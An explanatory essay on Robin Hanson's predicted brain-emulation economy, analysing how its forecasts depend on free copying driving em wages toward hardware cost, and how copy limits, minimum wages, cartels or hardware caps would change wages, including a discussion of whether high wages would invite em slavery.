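# How much of the predicted brain-emulation economy depends on free copying and low wages

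## What is the emulation economy, and what is predicted about it?

The emulation economy is a hypothetical future economy in which computer models of human brains do nearly all the work. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, first set it out in 1994, and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the standard account. An "em", short for "brain emulation", is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. An em made from a tax lawyer would know tax law and remember the lawyer's wedding. In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson points out that an em would need some convincing that it was an em, because the last thing it would remember is being a human about to go under the scanner.

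An emulation differs from a good imitation because it produces its behaviour by running the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation would either have the memory or be able to report that it didn't.

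Nobody is close to doing this for a human. The largest complete wiring map of a brain, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced in September in *A connectomics milestone*, comes from a male fruit fly and has about 166,000 neurons, while a human brain has 86 billion. Computers are further along than scans. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. But they derived their network from magnetic resonance images, which are far too coarse to show single synapses, so the simulation matches a human brain in size without reproducing any particular person's brain.

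### What an em can do that a person cannot

The first ability is copying. An operator can load an existing em onto blank hardware, creating a second em with exactly the same memories and habits. The two begin to differ from then on. The copy needs no childhood or schooling, and can immediately use the original's skills, such as drafting contracts.

An em can also run faster or slower, depending on how much hardware it gets. Hanson expects the cost to rise in proportion to speed, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to about a million times faster. A kilo-em, his word for an em that runs at 1,000 times human speed, costs roughly 1,000 times as much per calendar hour as an em at human speed. But it also experiences 1,000 times as many hours, so a minute of experience costs about the same for both. Below, an em's hardware cost therefore means the full cost of running it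 for one subjective minute (a minute as the em experiences it, not a calendar minute), including computers, energy, cooling and space.

An em is a file, so someone can store it, switch it off and restart it later, or send it over a network. Hanson estimates that ems could afford to save a backup at least every five subjective minutes. If an accident destroyed an em's computer, the em would then lose a few minutes of memory and have to pay for a new machine.

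The book assumes that nobody can redesign an em's mind beyond a limited set of tweaks. Hanson's example is that you can't combine one person's music with another's memory of Christmas, because nobody understands the brain well enough to edit it. He compares making an em to moving an old program onto a new computer with an emulator, a piece of software that makes the new machine look like the old one. The program runs without anyone having to know how it works. This assumption matters a great deal because it keeps ems psychologically human, so social scientists can use what they know about human workers, families and cities to make predictions about ems. If engineers could rebuild minds at will, there would be little reason to think that this knowledge applied.

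### From an essay to a book

Hanson (1994) outlined most of the emulation economy in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy*. "Upload" was then the usual word for an emulation. Hanson supposes that people learn to model small pieces of brain before they learn to write intelligent software from scratch, and argues that this would lead to cheap copies, a population explosion, falling wages, and a return of Darwinian selection among human values. Hanson calculates that an upload running about 260 times faster than a human could have a body 7 millimetres tall that draws about 16 watts, and that billions of these uploads could live and work in a single high-rise if it had enough power and cooling. Hanson also considers that governments might restrict or forbid copying, but thought that without a world government or strong agreements between countries, a ban on uploads would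 only delay them.

Hanson then developed a formal model and announced a first version online in 1998 as *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The resulting 2001 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adds machines that can fully replace human workers to a standard growth model. Uploads are one way to get such machines, but the model applies however the machines are made. With settings that Hanson calls conservative, output grows by 4.3% a year before the machines replace workers and by 45% a year afterwards, which cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 18 months. Wages meanwhile fall as fast as the price of computers. The much shorter doubling time in the book is based instead on how quickly factories can reproduce themselves and how growth has sped up in the past.

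By 2014, Hanson had moved on to social life. His chapter *What Will It Be Like To Be an Emulation?* (2014) describes how ems would show off, what they would identify with (mostly their work team), and why their cities would probably be toxic to ordinary humans. *The Age of Em* followed in June 2016. The revised paperback of June 2018 has four new sections, 18% more text and 42% more citations, but keeps the same scenario.

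The book assumes that when ems arrive, other kinds of artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability, so em labour will be in high demand for a long time. That premise looks less plausible now than when the book was written. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, predicts artificial general intelligence within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and concludes that human emulation is unlikely to come first. This counts heavily against the em world as a forecast, but much less against the reasoning that leads from the premises to the details, which readers can examine even if the premises never come true.

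### How the book reasons

Hanson assumes that ems exist and are cheap. He sets aside whether emulation is possible, whether an em would be conscious, and whether a copy of you would be you, which are the questions most writing about emulation asks. He goes through one field after another (physics, computer science, economics, sociology and more) and asks what its standard results imply for a world with ems. When a question gets hard, he moves on to the next one, an approach he openly compares to looking for his keys under the lamppost.

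He combines the answers into a single consistent scenario, which he calls the baseline. Where a number is uncertain, he picks either the most likely value or a simple one that makes further analysis easier, so the round figures are approximate. The baseline describes the em world once people have got used to it. It skips the transition because he thinks people are harder to predict during an upheaval.

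Hanson mainly uses supply and demand, and he assumes many buyers and sellers, little regulation, and nobody in charge. He wants to know what happens if people do as little as possible to prevent such a world, though he doesn't recommend it. In his analysis, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em, because anyone who can profit from another copy makes one. Here, the Malthusian assumption means that people copy ems freely and competitively until pay drops to near subsistence, which for an em is its hardware cost. It is named after Thomas Malthus, who argued that human populations tend to grow until most people are poor.

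The book derives low wages from cheap copying and competition. Many later chapters then start from low wages, which makes low wages a premise for most of the book's predictions. A reader can therefore assume high wages instead and rerun the same standard arguments.

### The predictions

*The Age of Em* contains hundreds of predictions, down to swearing and the plots of stories. These seven give most of the overall picture.

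- The typical em runs at about 1,000 times human speed, so that one calendar day gives it about 2.7 years of experience.
- Most ems live in a few very dense, hot cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans.
- The 1,000 most productive clans earn most of the wages, a clan being all the ems copied from one original human. (In his talk Hanson says "few hundred" instead.) The clans are enormous. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the first edition, speaks of billions of copies in each, possibly trillions.
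- Spurs do most of the work. A spur is a copy made for a short task and then ended or retired, and many of these tasks take about one subjective hour.
- Ems work perhaps 12 hours of every subjective day.
- The economy doubles every few weeks, where today's takes about 15 years.
- Ems hold values closer to those of farmers than to those of people in rich countries now. They care more about honour, order, hierarchy, religion and work, and less about leisure, travel, variety and sharing. (Attitudes to sex are an exception, and stay relaxed.)

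Hanson divides the human past into foraging, farming and industry, and thinks that growing rich has let people in the industrial era drift back towards the looser habits of foragers. Ems are poor in the sense that their pay barely covers their costs, although they spend their time in comfortable virtual surroundings and need never feel hunger or illness. Because they are poor in this sense, he expects them to move away from those habits.

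### Long lives on a short calendar

The book predicts that most ems will be short-lived spurs who last only a few hours. This is badly misleading as a description of a working life, because ems who continue past a single task have careers at least twice as long as a human one. Hanson describes both groups in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), an interview for a research group at MIT, and gives the second a useful career of perhaps a subjective century. The book's own summary is looser and puts retirement "within a subjective few centuries".

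An em running at 1,000 times human speed, or a kilo-em, would complete a 100-year career in about 36 calendar days, and a spur at that speed would finish a one-hour task in 3.6 seconds. Hanson guesses that the whole em era may last a year or two before something else replaces it, which a kilo-em would experience as one or two thousand years.

Even if the economy doubles every month, a kilo-em sees its world change several times more slowly than people see theirs change today, because it experiences a month as about 83 years (Hanson rounds this up to a century). An em that can no longer compete with younger ones can also live on after its career by retiring to a slower speed. Running at 1% of its working speed costs only 1% as much.

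Spurs have short subjective lives, but the ems they split off from live longer and have careers, marriages and retirements.

### Changing one assumption

After the same talk, an audience member asked Hanson whether abundant solar energy might make everyone in the em world wealthy. He answered that with very strong population control, the few remaining ems could all be rich. He added that such control would require intrusive worldwide coordination because copying is so easy. The book also mentions laws against copying, in a chapter of brief variations on the main scenario.

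Restricted copying here means that law, agreement or custom keeps the supply of em labour low enough for wages to stay well above hardware cost. The book's other assumptions stay the same, so ems are still cheap to run, fast and psychologically human. It isn't clear from the list which of the seven predictions would still follow under this premise. A prediction may depend on fast hardware, many copies, low pay, or employers copying only the most productive people, and some clearly depend on more than one of these.

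## Why would free copying push wages down to the cost of hardware?

Suppose an em who practises tax law earns $10 per subjective hour of work and costs $1 an hour to run. Copying the file costs almost nothing, so anyone who can rent blank hardware and get the em's agreement can set up a second tax lawyer and clear $9 an hour. The new lawyer has to win clients, which brings the going rate down a little. Another copy remains profitable as long as the rate is above the running cost, so people keep making copies until the rate falls to about $1.

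The number of copies needed to push wages down to the cost of hardware depends on demand. If each doubling of the number of tax lawyers cuts their pay by 30%, the wage falls from $10 to $1 in under seven doublings, by which point there are roughly 90 lawyers for every original one. The wage ratio, an em's wage per subjective minute divided by its hardware cost per subjective minute, also falls from 10 to 1.

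Hanson first explained this in 1994 using the example of a contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. She agrees to be copied if the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. Neither of them needs savings, because a lender can pay for the new hardware and be repaid from the copy's wages. She keeps agreeing to more copies until wages fall to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. That income is close to the cost of hardware only if some capable people will accept very little more than that cost.

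In an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson adds two more items to the wage. One is the cost of training an em for the job, divided by the number of trained copies. If training a tax lawyer costs $1 million and there are a million copies, each has to earn back only $1 over its career. The other is the extra pay needed to get two productive ems to compete for the same kind of job.

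### Births and copies

Malthus argued in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, as it did in the young United States, while food production grows at best by a fixed amount over the same period. Starting from a Britain of seven million people, after a century there would be 112 million people and food for 35 million. In practice, population never outgrows food by that much. Extra labourers push wages down and food prices up, so people put off marrying and the population stops growing. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to plough more land, life gets easier, and the cycle starts again.

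With humans this feedback is slow. In a review of research on the Malthusian trap, Deseau reports that studies of England mostly find that half of a shock takes about a century to fade, though other work finds a much faster response. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, found that the pull toward subsistence was weak enough for English wages to stay away from it for long periods even before the Industrial Revolution. The em population, by contrast, can grow as fast as factories can make computers. Hanson (1998) argued in a mailing-list post that once the possible growth rate is high enough, raising it further doesn't change the outcome.

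Malthus's labourers get poorer because each has less land to work, but Hanson's argument doesn't depend on land or anything else running out. Em wages would fall for the same reason that the price of a pocket calculator falls towards what it costs to make: anyone who charges much more attracts competitors. This may be why the argument persuades people who otherwise reject Malthus. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a 2016 review for Econlib, calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans and some of the other claims in Hanson's book insane, but accepts that the model works once people can copy minds like software.

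### What the argument needs

The argument depends on some people being willing to have copies of themselves work for low pay. Hanson conceded in 1994 that few of the people who would make productive uploads would work at subsistence, and that if values stayed fixed, this reluctance would stop the fall in wages. But he argues that selection would change which values are common. If 99 tax lawyers in 100 refuse, copies of the hundredth can fill every vacancy, and before long nearly all tax lawyers share the hundredth's attitudes. The argument therefore requires only a few willing people. That seems a safe assumption, provided that the willing lawyer is about as good as the ones who refused. Hanson expects ems to give up "frills" but keep whatever spending makes them more productive in the long run, so selection doesn't favour misery for its own sake.

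For wages to fall to the cost of hardware, ems must also fail to organise. A footnote in Hanson's 1994 essay says there must be enough willing uploads that they can't effectively conspire to keep wages high. A cartel of clans would have the usual trouble with members who cheat. If tax lawyers were priced at $10 and hardware at $1, a clan that left the agreement could offer lawyers at $8 and take most of the market. Agreement is much easier within a single clan, and Hanson expects some clans to decide centrally how many copies to make so that they can recover their training costs. A clan with no close rival could therefore limit its numbers and charge well above cost, so low wages depend mostly on competition between clans.

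Free copying doesn't push wages to zero, because the software costs nothing to copy but every working copy occupies a processor, as Zhu (2026) explains in *Who Prices Cognitive Labor in the Age of Agents?*. Zhu studies today's AI agents and derives a ceiling on what a human can earn for work that an agent can also do. The ceiling is the hourly rent of a processor, multiplied by the processor-hours that an hour of agent work takes and by the hours of agent work that replace one human hour. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, each agent uses one processor, and an agent is as productive as a human, the ceiling is $2 an hour, and doubling the rent would double it.

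Hardware supply therefore largely determines how low em wages go in dollars, but it has much less effect on the wage ratio. If factories can't keep up with demand, employers bid against each other for the available computers, and the rent rises to the level of the wage. In the tax-law example, the rent might rise from $1 to $10 while the wage stays the same. The lawyers would be just as close to subsistence as before, and the extra $9 would go to whoever owned the computers. Some of those owners could be ems. *“Evicting” brain emulations*, a post on Hanson's blog, points out that an em with capital can invest it at the same return as anyone else, while an em without capital earns only subsistence.

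Finally, wages would fall to the cost of hardware only if nobody enforced a ban on copying. Hanson's main doubt about such bans is that the temptation to break them grows with the wage ratio. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?* he imagines ems that cost $10 a year to create in a market where wages are $100 a year, and expects many people to run hidden slaves. He also told io9 that places with high minimum wages would lose out to places without them. These are good reasons to expect leaks, but they don't establish how large the leaks would be. If a law held the wage ratio at 5 despite some smuggling, the Malthusian assumption would still be false.

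### How close to subsistence?

Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of renting em hardware and its utilities by the time ems from 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and there are 1,000 useful tweaks to apply to their minds. Having this many humans and tweaks presumably matters because it narrows the gap between the best and second-best candidates. With three scanned humans, the best tax lawyer might be twice as good as the next and could charge more for it. With a thousand humans and a thousand tweaks, there are up to a million candidates even if each em gets only one tweak, and the second-best is probably almost as good as the best.

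A factor of four is a lot of room for something that goes by the name of subsistence. In the example it allows a wage of anything up to $4 an hour. Some of the gap pays for rest, because an em has to rent its hardware while it sleeps as well as while it works. Hanson gave io9 the case of an em that works eight hours and rests for 16, which costs three times as much per working hour as a copy that works eight hours and then ends. If an em runs for the whole subjective day and has no other income, the break-even points are:

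| Hours worked per subjective day | Wage ratio needed to cover hardware |
|---|---|
| 24 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 |
| 8 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 |

An em with a wage ratio of 4 could live on six hours of work a day, or work 12 and have half its pay left over, while an em with a wage ratio of exactly 1 would have to work all 24 hours and never sleep. Hanson's version of the Malthusian assumption is much looser than bare survival and covers very different lives.

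People disagree about whether anything would be left over after rest and training. Hanson thinks a little would be. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft of new text for the paperback, he argues that however fierce the competition, the best em at a job can charge extra for the amount by which it beats the second best. To estimate that amount, he treats the best clan as the top draw from 10 billion people. On a normal distribution, the top draw is about 6.4 standard deviations above the average and about 0.15 above the runner-up. Converted to productivity using today's spread of wages, these gaps make the best person in the world at a task four to five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3% more productive than the second best. If ems are most productive at 70 hours a week, the best clan could use its 3% advantage to take 20 extra minutes of leisure a day.

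Hanson considers this an underestimate, partly because real abilities have more extreme outliers than a normal distribution. He also notes that each of the five richest people has recently been about 10% richer than the next, and a gap of that size would allow an hour a day. Clans could also gain time by colluding. If the top two agreed on wages and competed only with the third, the first could take 30 extra minutes instead of 20, and the second could take 10 instead of none.

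Commenters on Hanson's blog replied that wages must equal hardware cost exactly. They argued that whenever computing time becomes available, somebody auctions it, and many stored ems would bid everything they could earn rather than not run. Even the best em has to compete with its own copies, which are equally good and will work for slightly less. A clan can forbid its members to undercut each other, but a single defector is enough to end the arrangement. Hanson answered that a clan pays for its members' training and marketing in return for a share of their wages, so members can't accept jobs at bare hardware cost, and that clans without such contracts go bankrupt.

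This answer explains why the wage must exceed the hardware cost, since somebody must pay for training, but it doesn't show that any em benefits from the difference. Money that repays training costs isn't surplus, and the clan may keep any surplus beyond that. When another reader pressed him, Hanson agreed that it isn't obvious how clans would spend it. The 3% also depends on clans being able to hold their own members to a contract, which he mostly asserts without supporting argument.

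In his review of *The Age of Em*, Peter McCluskey asks whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence, and reads Hanson as hinting at 50%. An unsigned commenter on the review, who sounds like Hanson, guesses that 10% is typical. That guess can be consistent with the factor of four if the factor includes rest and training and the 10% is what remains after them.

McCluskey also doubts that ems should be called "poor". He thinks it is at least as reasonable to describe them as rich people with high living expenses, and knows of no objective unit for deciding between the two descriptions. An em spends nearly all its income on being able to think, but the little left over buys a lot, because a spectacular virtual house costs almost nothing compared with the hardware for a mind. McCluskey finds only one paragraph in the book where the choice of description matters, which is about whether ems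 deserve charity more than people do today. But the predicted return to farmers' values also depends on ems counting as poor.

### Newer models of labour that can be copied

Economists have recently asked what would happen to human wages if machines could do every job. These machines needn't be emulations, but the same logic applies because they can be copied. Barnett's article for the research group Epoch AI, *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), starts from a textbook formula for output, Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ. Here L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add, which in this formula is a × A × Lᵃ⁻¹ × Kᵇ. Since a is less than 1, the wage falls as labour grows unless capital or technology grows too.

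With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, wages fall by 84% if machines multiply the labour force by 100 and capital stays the same. If capital also grows a hundredfold, wages don't change. Barnett gets a lasting fall by adding a factor such as land, which investment can't increase. a and b then add up to less than 1. If a stays at 0.6 and b is 0.3, a hundredfold rise in both labour and capital cuts wages by 37%.

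Better technology can raise wages faster than copying lowers them, and Barnett thinks this may continue for many years after such machines arrive. But technology has physical limits, and once progress slows, wages fall towards the cost of the energy needed to run the machines. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below human subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years, and 2 in 3 within 100.

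Barnett's long-run floor for wages is the same as Hanson's. Both are the running cost of a machine that can do the job. They differ on how soon wages get there and on whether anything has to be scarce. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, by the economist Philip Trammell, helps explain why. If investors can build more of everything, adding robots is like adding people, and wages needn't fall. A worker's wage then matches the return on the capital needed to make a robot that can replace the worker, so the wage is high if the robot is expensive and low if it is cheap. This is Hanson's result, a wage ratio near 1, but it doesn't imply that the wage is low in dollars. Hanson also gets low dollar wages because he assumes that ems are cheap to run.

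Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) is even closer to Hanson on what sets wages. In its model, computers can do any job given enough computing power, which grows without limit. Machines eventually take over all the work that growth depends on, though people may keep some other work, such as hospitality or live performance. A person's wage then settles at the value of the computing power needed to replace them, or somewhat below it for work that stays human. If the machine is an em, the wage ratio is exactly 1, as the commenters on Hanson's blog wanted.

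But Restrepo also proves that human workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before the machines. If they didn't, some of them could move to a zone without machines, work as before, and produce more than they were being paid. Hanson, by contrast, expects humans to be unable to live on wages. Restrepo's proof assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. As Restrepo notes, it fails if the zone has to compete with the machine economy for land or energy. Dense, hot em cities might well outbid the zone for both.

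The models also treat computers differently. In Restrepo's model, computing power grows on a fixed schedule, so high wages don't lead anyone to build more computers, and the value of each unit of computing power settles at a constant level. In Hanson's argument, people build more computers when wages are high, and wages fall as computers keep getting cheaper.

Restrepo predicts that labour's share of income will fall to zero and Hanson predicts that it will rise, mostly because they define labour differently. Restrepo counts only humans as labour, so whatever a machine earns goes to the owner of the computer. Hanson counts ems as workers, so the same money is first paid as a wage, and nearly all of it is then spent on renting hardware.

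## What would have to change for wages to stay high?

Free copying drives the wage ratio towards 1 because making another copy is profitable as long as its wage exceeds the cost of its hardware. For wages to stay high, something has to stop people from supplying much of that extra work. Hanson's scenario already allows wages of up to about four times hardware cost, so a wage ratio of 3 would be consistent with it.

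If ems earn, for example, 10 times what they cost to run, and the book's other assumptions hold, an em that costs $1 per subjective hour earns $10 for each subjective hour of work. It can then pay for a subjective day of hardware with 2.4 hours of work.

The limit on copying also has to last, because a rule that only slows copying just delays the fall in wages. This is consistent with Hanson's argument in a 1998 post that the exact growth rate hardly matters. If the law let each em make one copy a year, the population would double annually. If wages fell in proportion, a ratio of 10 would drop to 1 after three and a third doublings, so the high wages would be gone in a little over three years unless demand for labour grew as quickly.

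### How tight would the limit have to be?

That depends on how badly employers want em labour, which economists measure by the elasticity of demand, e. If e is 2, a 1% rise in wages makes employers buy about 2% less labour. If e is 0.5, they buy only about 0.5% less. With free copying the wage equals hardware cost, and if e is the same all along the demand curve, then

wage ratio = (freely supplied labour / permitted labour)^(1/e)

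| e | Wage ratio if the limit is a tenth of the free supply | Limit needed for a wage ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 1/100 of the free supply |
| 1 | 10 | 1/10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | about 1/3 |

For the tax lawyers whose pay fell by 30% each time their number doubled, e is about 1.9. Forbidding nine-tenths of them would raise the wage ratio only to about 3.3. The textbook formula in Barnett's article gives an e of 2.5 if capital stays fixed and labour's exponent is 0.6, and the same limit would then raise the ratio to 2.5. In both cases, ems stay within Hanson's factor of four despite a limit that sounds drastic.

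The ratios in the table are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because nobody knows what e would be in an economy where ems do nearly all the work. The book assumes that other artificial intelligence is less than halfway to human ability, which suggests a low figure, since employers would have little to use in place of an em. The formula also keeps capital and technology fixed and starts from a ratio of exactly 1. If rest and training hold the free-copying ratio at 2, every ratio in the middle column doubles.

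A fixed limit on labour raises the wage ratio more as computers get cheaper. The wage depends on how much labour the law permits, so halving the hardware cost under the same limit doubles the ratio, whatever the value of e.

Most of the cost of limiting labour falls on people other than the ems. In 2000 the programmer Hal Finney argued to Hanson on a mailing list that every upload who makes a copy lowers the wages of the others, so uploads could end up in a situation that none of them wanted. Hanson replied that anyone who makes a better product also hurts competitors, and that in a competitive market the buyers gain at least what the sellers lose. The formula gives a consistent result. With e at 1 and a limit of one tenth, for every dollar that ems would have earned under free copying, employers lose about $2.30, while the gap between wages and hardware cost is $0.90. Finney's worry still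 matters to anyone who cares how well off the average em is, and Hanson acknowledged that people usually argue for smaller populations this way. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's discussion of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hanson bluntly described the alternative to free copying as abundance for those who already exist and the worst possible poverty for those who don't yet.

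### Five restrictions

A government could limit **copies per person**, but it would first have to decide whether a copy counts as a person. If it does, allowing each person just one new copy per round would let the population double every round, turning one em into a billion after 30 rounds. To prevent this, the allowance has to belong to the original human and cover copies of copies. Even then, ten copies of each of the more than 8 billion living humans would make over 80 billion ems. The limit might change who works more than how much work gets done, because employers could no longer fill a profession from one clan.

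A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* proposed a scheme that looks similar, in which the law treats a person and all of that person's copies as one "citizen unit". Each unit has a fixed number of votes and a basic income, and may make as many copies as it can support. Copies who want to form a new unit wait for a place in a yearly quota, which depends on economic growth. The scheme would protect the income of units that chose to stay small, but it wouldn't protect wages, since one unit could still send a billion workers into the market. Another commenter pointed out that most ems might well live in the crowded, poor units.

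A limit on **the total number of ems** closes that gap. Employers could still choose whom to copy, so a billion permits could all go to copies of the same few hundred people. They could also run those ems faster, which matters more.

Under a **minimum wage**, anyone could make copies, but no one could hire them for less than the legal minimum. UCLA Anderson Review gives the textbook account, in which a wage floor above the market rate reduces the hours that employers will pay for, and a high enough floor leaves workers as a group worse off. The same article notes that real minimum wages don't necessarily destroy jobs. In the formula, workers as a group lose when e is above 1. Ems without jobs could wait in storage at almost no cost, so the queue for work might be very long. The law would also have to set the wage per subjective hour, because $10 per calendar hour is one cent per subjective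 hour to a kilo-em. It would have to regulate hardware charges too, because an employer who also owns the computers could pay an em $10 and take $9 of it back by overcharging for hardware.

**Clans could agree** to limit their numbers, a possibility that the book's wage argument sets aside in a passage reproduced in Caplan's review for Econlib. But even a successful cartel might not raise wages much. By the standard formula for monopoly pricing, a cartel that wants the largest total surplus sets the wage ratio at e/(e − 1), where e is the elasticity of demand for labor. If e is 2, the best ratio is 2, because many copies at a small margin earn more in total than a few at a large one. The cartel would choose a ratio of 10 only if e were about 1.1. (If e is 1 or less, the formula gives no best ratio, and the cartel always gains by cutting numbers further.) So clans could collude perfectly and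 still choose wages that Hanson would call Malthusian, unless they cared more about each member's pay than about the clan's total.

Clans would also have to punish cheats. A commenter on Overcoming Bias asked what an em has to lose by breaking such a contract when the alternative is not running at all. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest one answer, "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. They expect better coordination tools to help companies form cartels, though the same tools could help governments break them up.

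Finally, a government could limit **computing hardware** rather than restrict ems directly. Ems need hardware for every subjective minute they run, so this caps the total work they can do, however many there are and however fast they run. But copying is still free, so hardware rent rises, as in any shortage of computers, until it takes nearly all of the wage, and the wage ratio stays close to 1. The effect on employers is the same as if copying were restricted, but ems live much as they do in Hanson's book.

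### Fewer ems, running faster

A limit on the number of ems can completely fail to keep wages high even if everyone obeys it, because faster ems do more work. An em's cost rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so one billion kilo-ems (ems running at a thousand times human speed) supply as much work as one trillion ems at human speed, for about the same hardware cost.

Suppose free copying would produce a trillion ems at human speed, and the law permits a billion. With e at 1, the government expects a wage ratio of 1,000. But an employer who can't get a second tax lawyer can run the first one twice as fast. Each extra subjective hour costs $1 and brings in work worth far more, just as an hour from a copy would. Other employers do the same, and by the time the permitted ems run at 1,000 times human speed, the ratio is back to 1. The law therefore has to limit effective labour, which is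 the number of ems multiplied by their average speed.

This is an inference from Hanson's cost rule, and one of its limits is a ceiling on speed. The rule holds up to about a million times human speed, and Hanson's typical em already runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it could run about 1,000 times faster. A limit on the number of ems would therefore start to raise wages by itself only if it allowed fewer than a thousandth of the ems that free copying would produce.

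Some work can't go faster because it has to wait for the physical world. An em steering a supertanker gains nothing from experiencing each hour at sea as six weeks, and Hanson told io9 that ems who run big, slow systems can be slow themselves. The number of ems matters in these jobs, although one fast em might look after many ships in turn. Numbers also matter when work requires many different skills, because one fast em probably can't master a thousand trades as a thousand ems could between them.

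The effect of a permit limit also depends on whether the law counts the ems running at one time or every em ever made. A kilo-em finishes a 100-year career in about 36 days. If its permit then passes to a fresh copy, the employer needs no extra permits to run ems fast. If the law counts every em ever made, the permit is used up after those 36 days, and a billion permits allow a billion careers in total.

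If a government limited only the number of ems, employers could get more labor by running each one faster. The government could prevent this by limiting speed as well, or by licensing subjective hours directly. A minimum wage per subjective hour would also work, because an employer who doubled an em's speed would have to pay it twice as much per calendar hour.

### Who gets the other nine dollars?

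When an hour of work sells for $10 and costs $1 in hardware, somebody receives the remaining $9. It need not be the em.

A government could limit effective labour by requiring a permit for each subjective hour of work. If investors own the permits and rent them out, any number of stored ems would work for a little over $1, and their bids against each other raise the rent to about $9. Employers pay high wages, which appear in the statistics, but the em that does the work has next to nothing left. The em keeps the $9 only if it owns the permit and can neither sell it nor be made to sign it away.

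| Arrangement | What the em keeps per hour, after hardware | Who receives the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Permit that the em owns and can't transfer | $9 | nobody |
| Permits that the clan holds | whatever the clan allows | the clan |
| Permits for rent on an open market | close to nothing | permit holders |
| Tax of $9 per subjective hour | close to nothing | the state |
| Limit on hardware, with free copying | close to nothing | owners of computers |
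| Slavery | nothing | the em's owner |

The tax is the arrangement closest to what Hanson has recommended. In 1994 he advised politicians who felt they had to act to tax uploads and copies instead of banning them, and to give the money to the people who would otherwise lose. He admitted in a footnote that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. A tax also needs much of the same enforcement as a limit. When Hanson discussed redistribution to ems on his blog, Overcoming Bias, a commenter wondered why a government able to enforce taxes wouldn't also regulate the creation of ems.

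Lenders could also take a share. Hanson argues in his essay that if a large part of uploads' wages went to repaying loans, most ordinary humans could end up richer. This depends on uploads competing hard for loans, and an upload with a secure permit of its own could negotiate better terms.

Some predictions depend on what employers pay for em labour, and others on how much of that money ems keep. An employer paying $10 an hour will economise on em labour whoever gets the money, but an em can take the afternoon off only if it keeps some of it. From here on, "restricted copying" means a limit on effective labour that holds the wage ratio at about 10, with working ems keeping most of the gap.

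### Would high wages bring back slavery?

In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, Hanson argues that high wages could be worse for ems than low ones, borrowing from a 2006 piece on Russian serfdom by the economist Paul Krugman. Owning a labourer is worthwhile only if hiring a free one would cost much more than the owned labourer's keep. By 1300 Europe was crowded and wages were low, and serfdom had faded because landowners had little use for it. In sixteenth-century Russia, gunpowder made the steppe nomads less dangerous and opened up rich new land. Labour became scarce, and the ruling class forced peasants into serfdom to avoid paying the higher wages they could now demand. Hanson concludes that a minimum wage for ems would tempt people to enslave them, and that letting wages fall would protect them much more reliably.

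Slaves may work badly, as one reader commenting on Econlib (2016) insisted, but another replied that this matters only if the loss is bigger than the gap between a slave's keep and a free worker's wage. An owner profits whenever a slave's output, as a fraction of a free worker's, is greater than the slave's keep as a fraction of the free worker's wage. If the wage is 1.1 times the keep, the slave has to be at least 91% as productive as a free worker, but if it is 10 times the keep, just over 10% is enough.

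High wages would also make guards affordable. A commenter on *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson's review of the economics of slavery on the blog Overcoming Bias, observed that if ems earn 0.1% more than subsistence, a monitor that costs 0.1% as much as an em uses up the whole profit. If wages were ten times subsistence, an owner could assign every slave a full-time guard, itself a slave costing $1 an hour, and still make a profit of $8 an hour.

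Critics mostly accept this arithmetic but doubt that wages decide how ems would be treated. Caplan (2016) thinks most ems would effectively be slaves even at subsistence wages, because humans would control which brains to copy and what the copies wake up to, and few people would sympathize enough to give ems legal protection. He also expects owners to breed ems for docility. Peter McCluskey replied that human owners would struggle to supervise such fast workers. He estimates that an owner who checked in once a day would see an ordinary em about once every three or four years of the em's time, roughly as often as the owners of a sailing ship heard from a crew on the longest voyages.

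Other objections concern what counts as slavery. One commenter on Overcoming Bias argued that an em is a slave at any wage if the owner of its hardware will delete it for not working. Another pointed out that if the threat of pain makes ems work harder, those who volunteer for it will outcompete the rest, even if no one is enslaved. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson answers the first kind of complaint by saying that most humans who ever lived were poor, yet their lives were unlike a slave's. That seems right as history, but it's less reassuring about ems, because the owner of an em's hardware can switch the em off, a power landlords didn't have over poor peasants.

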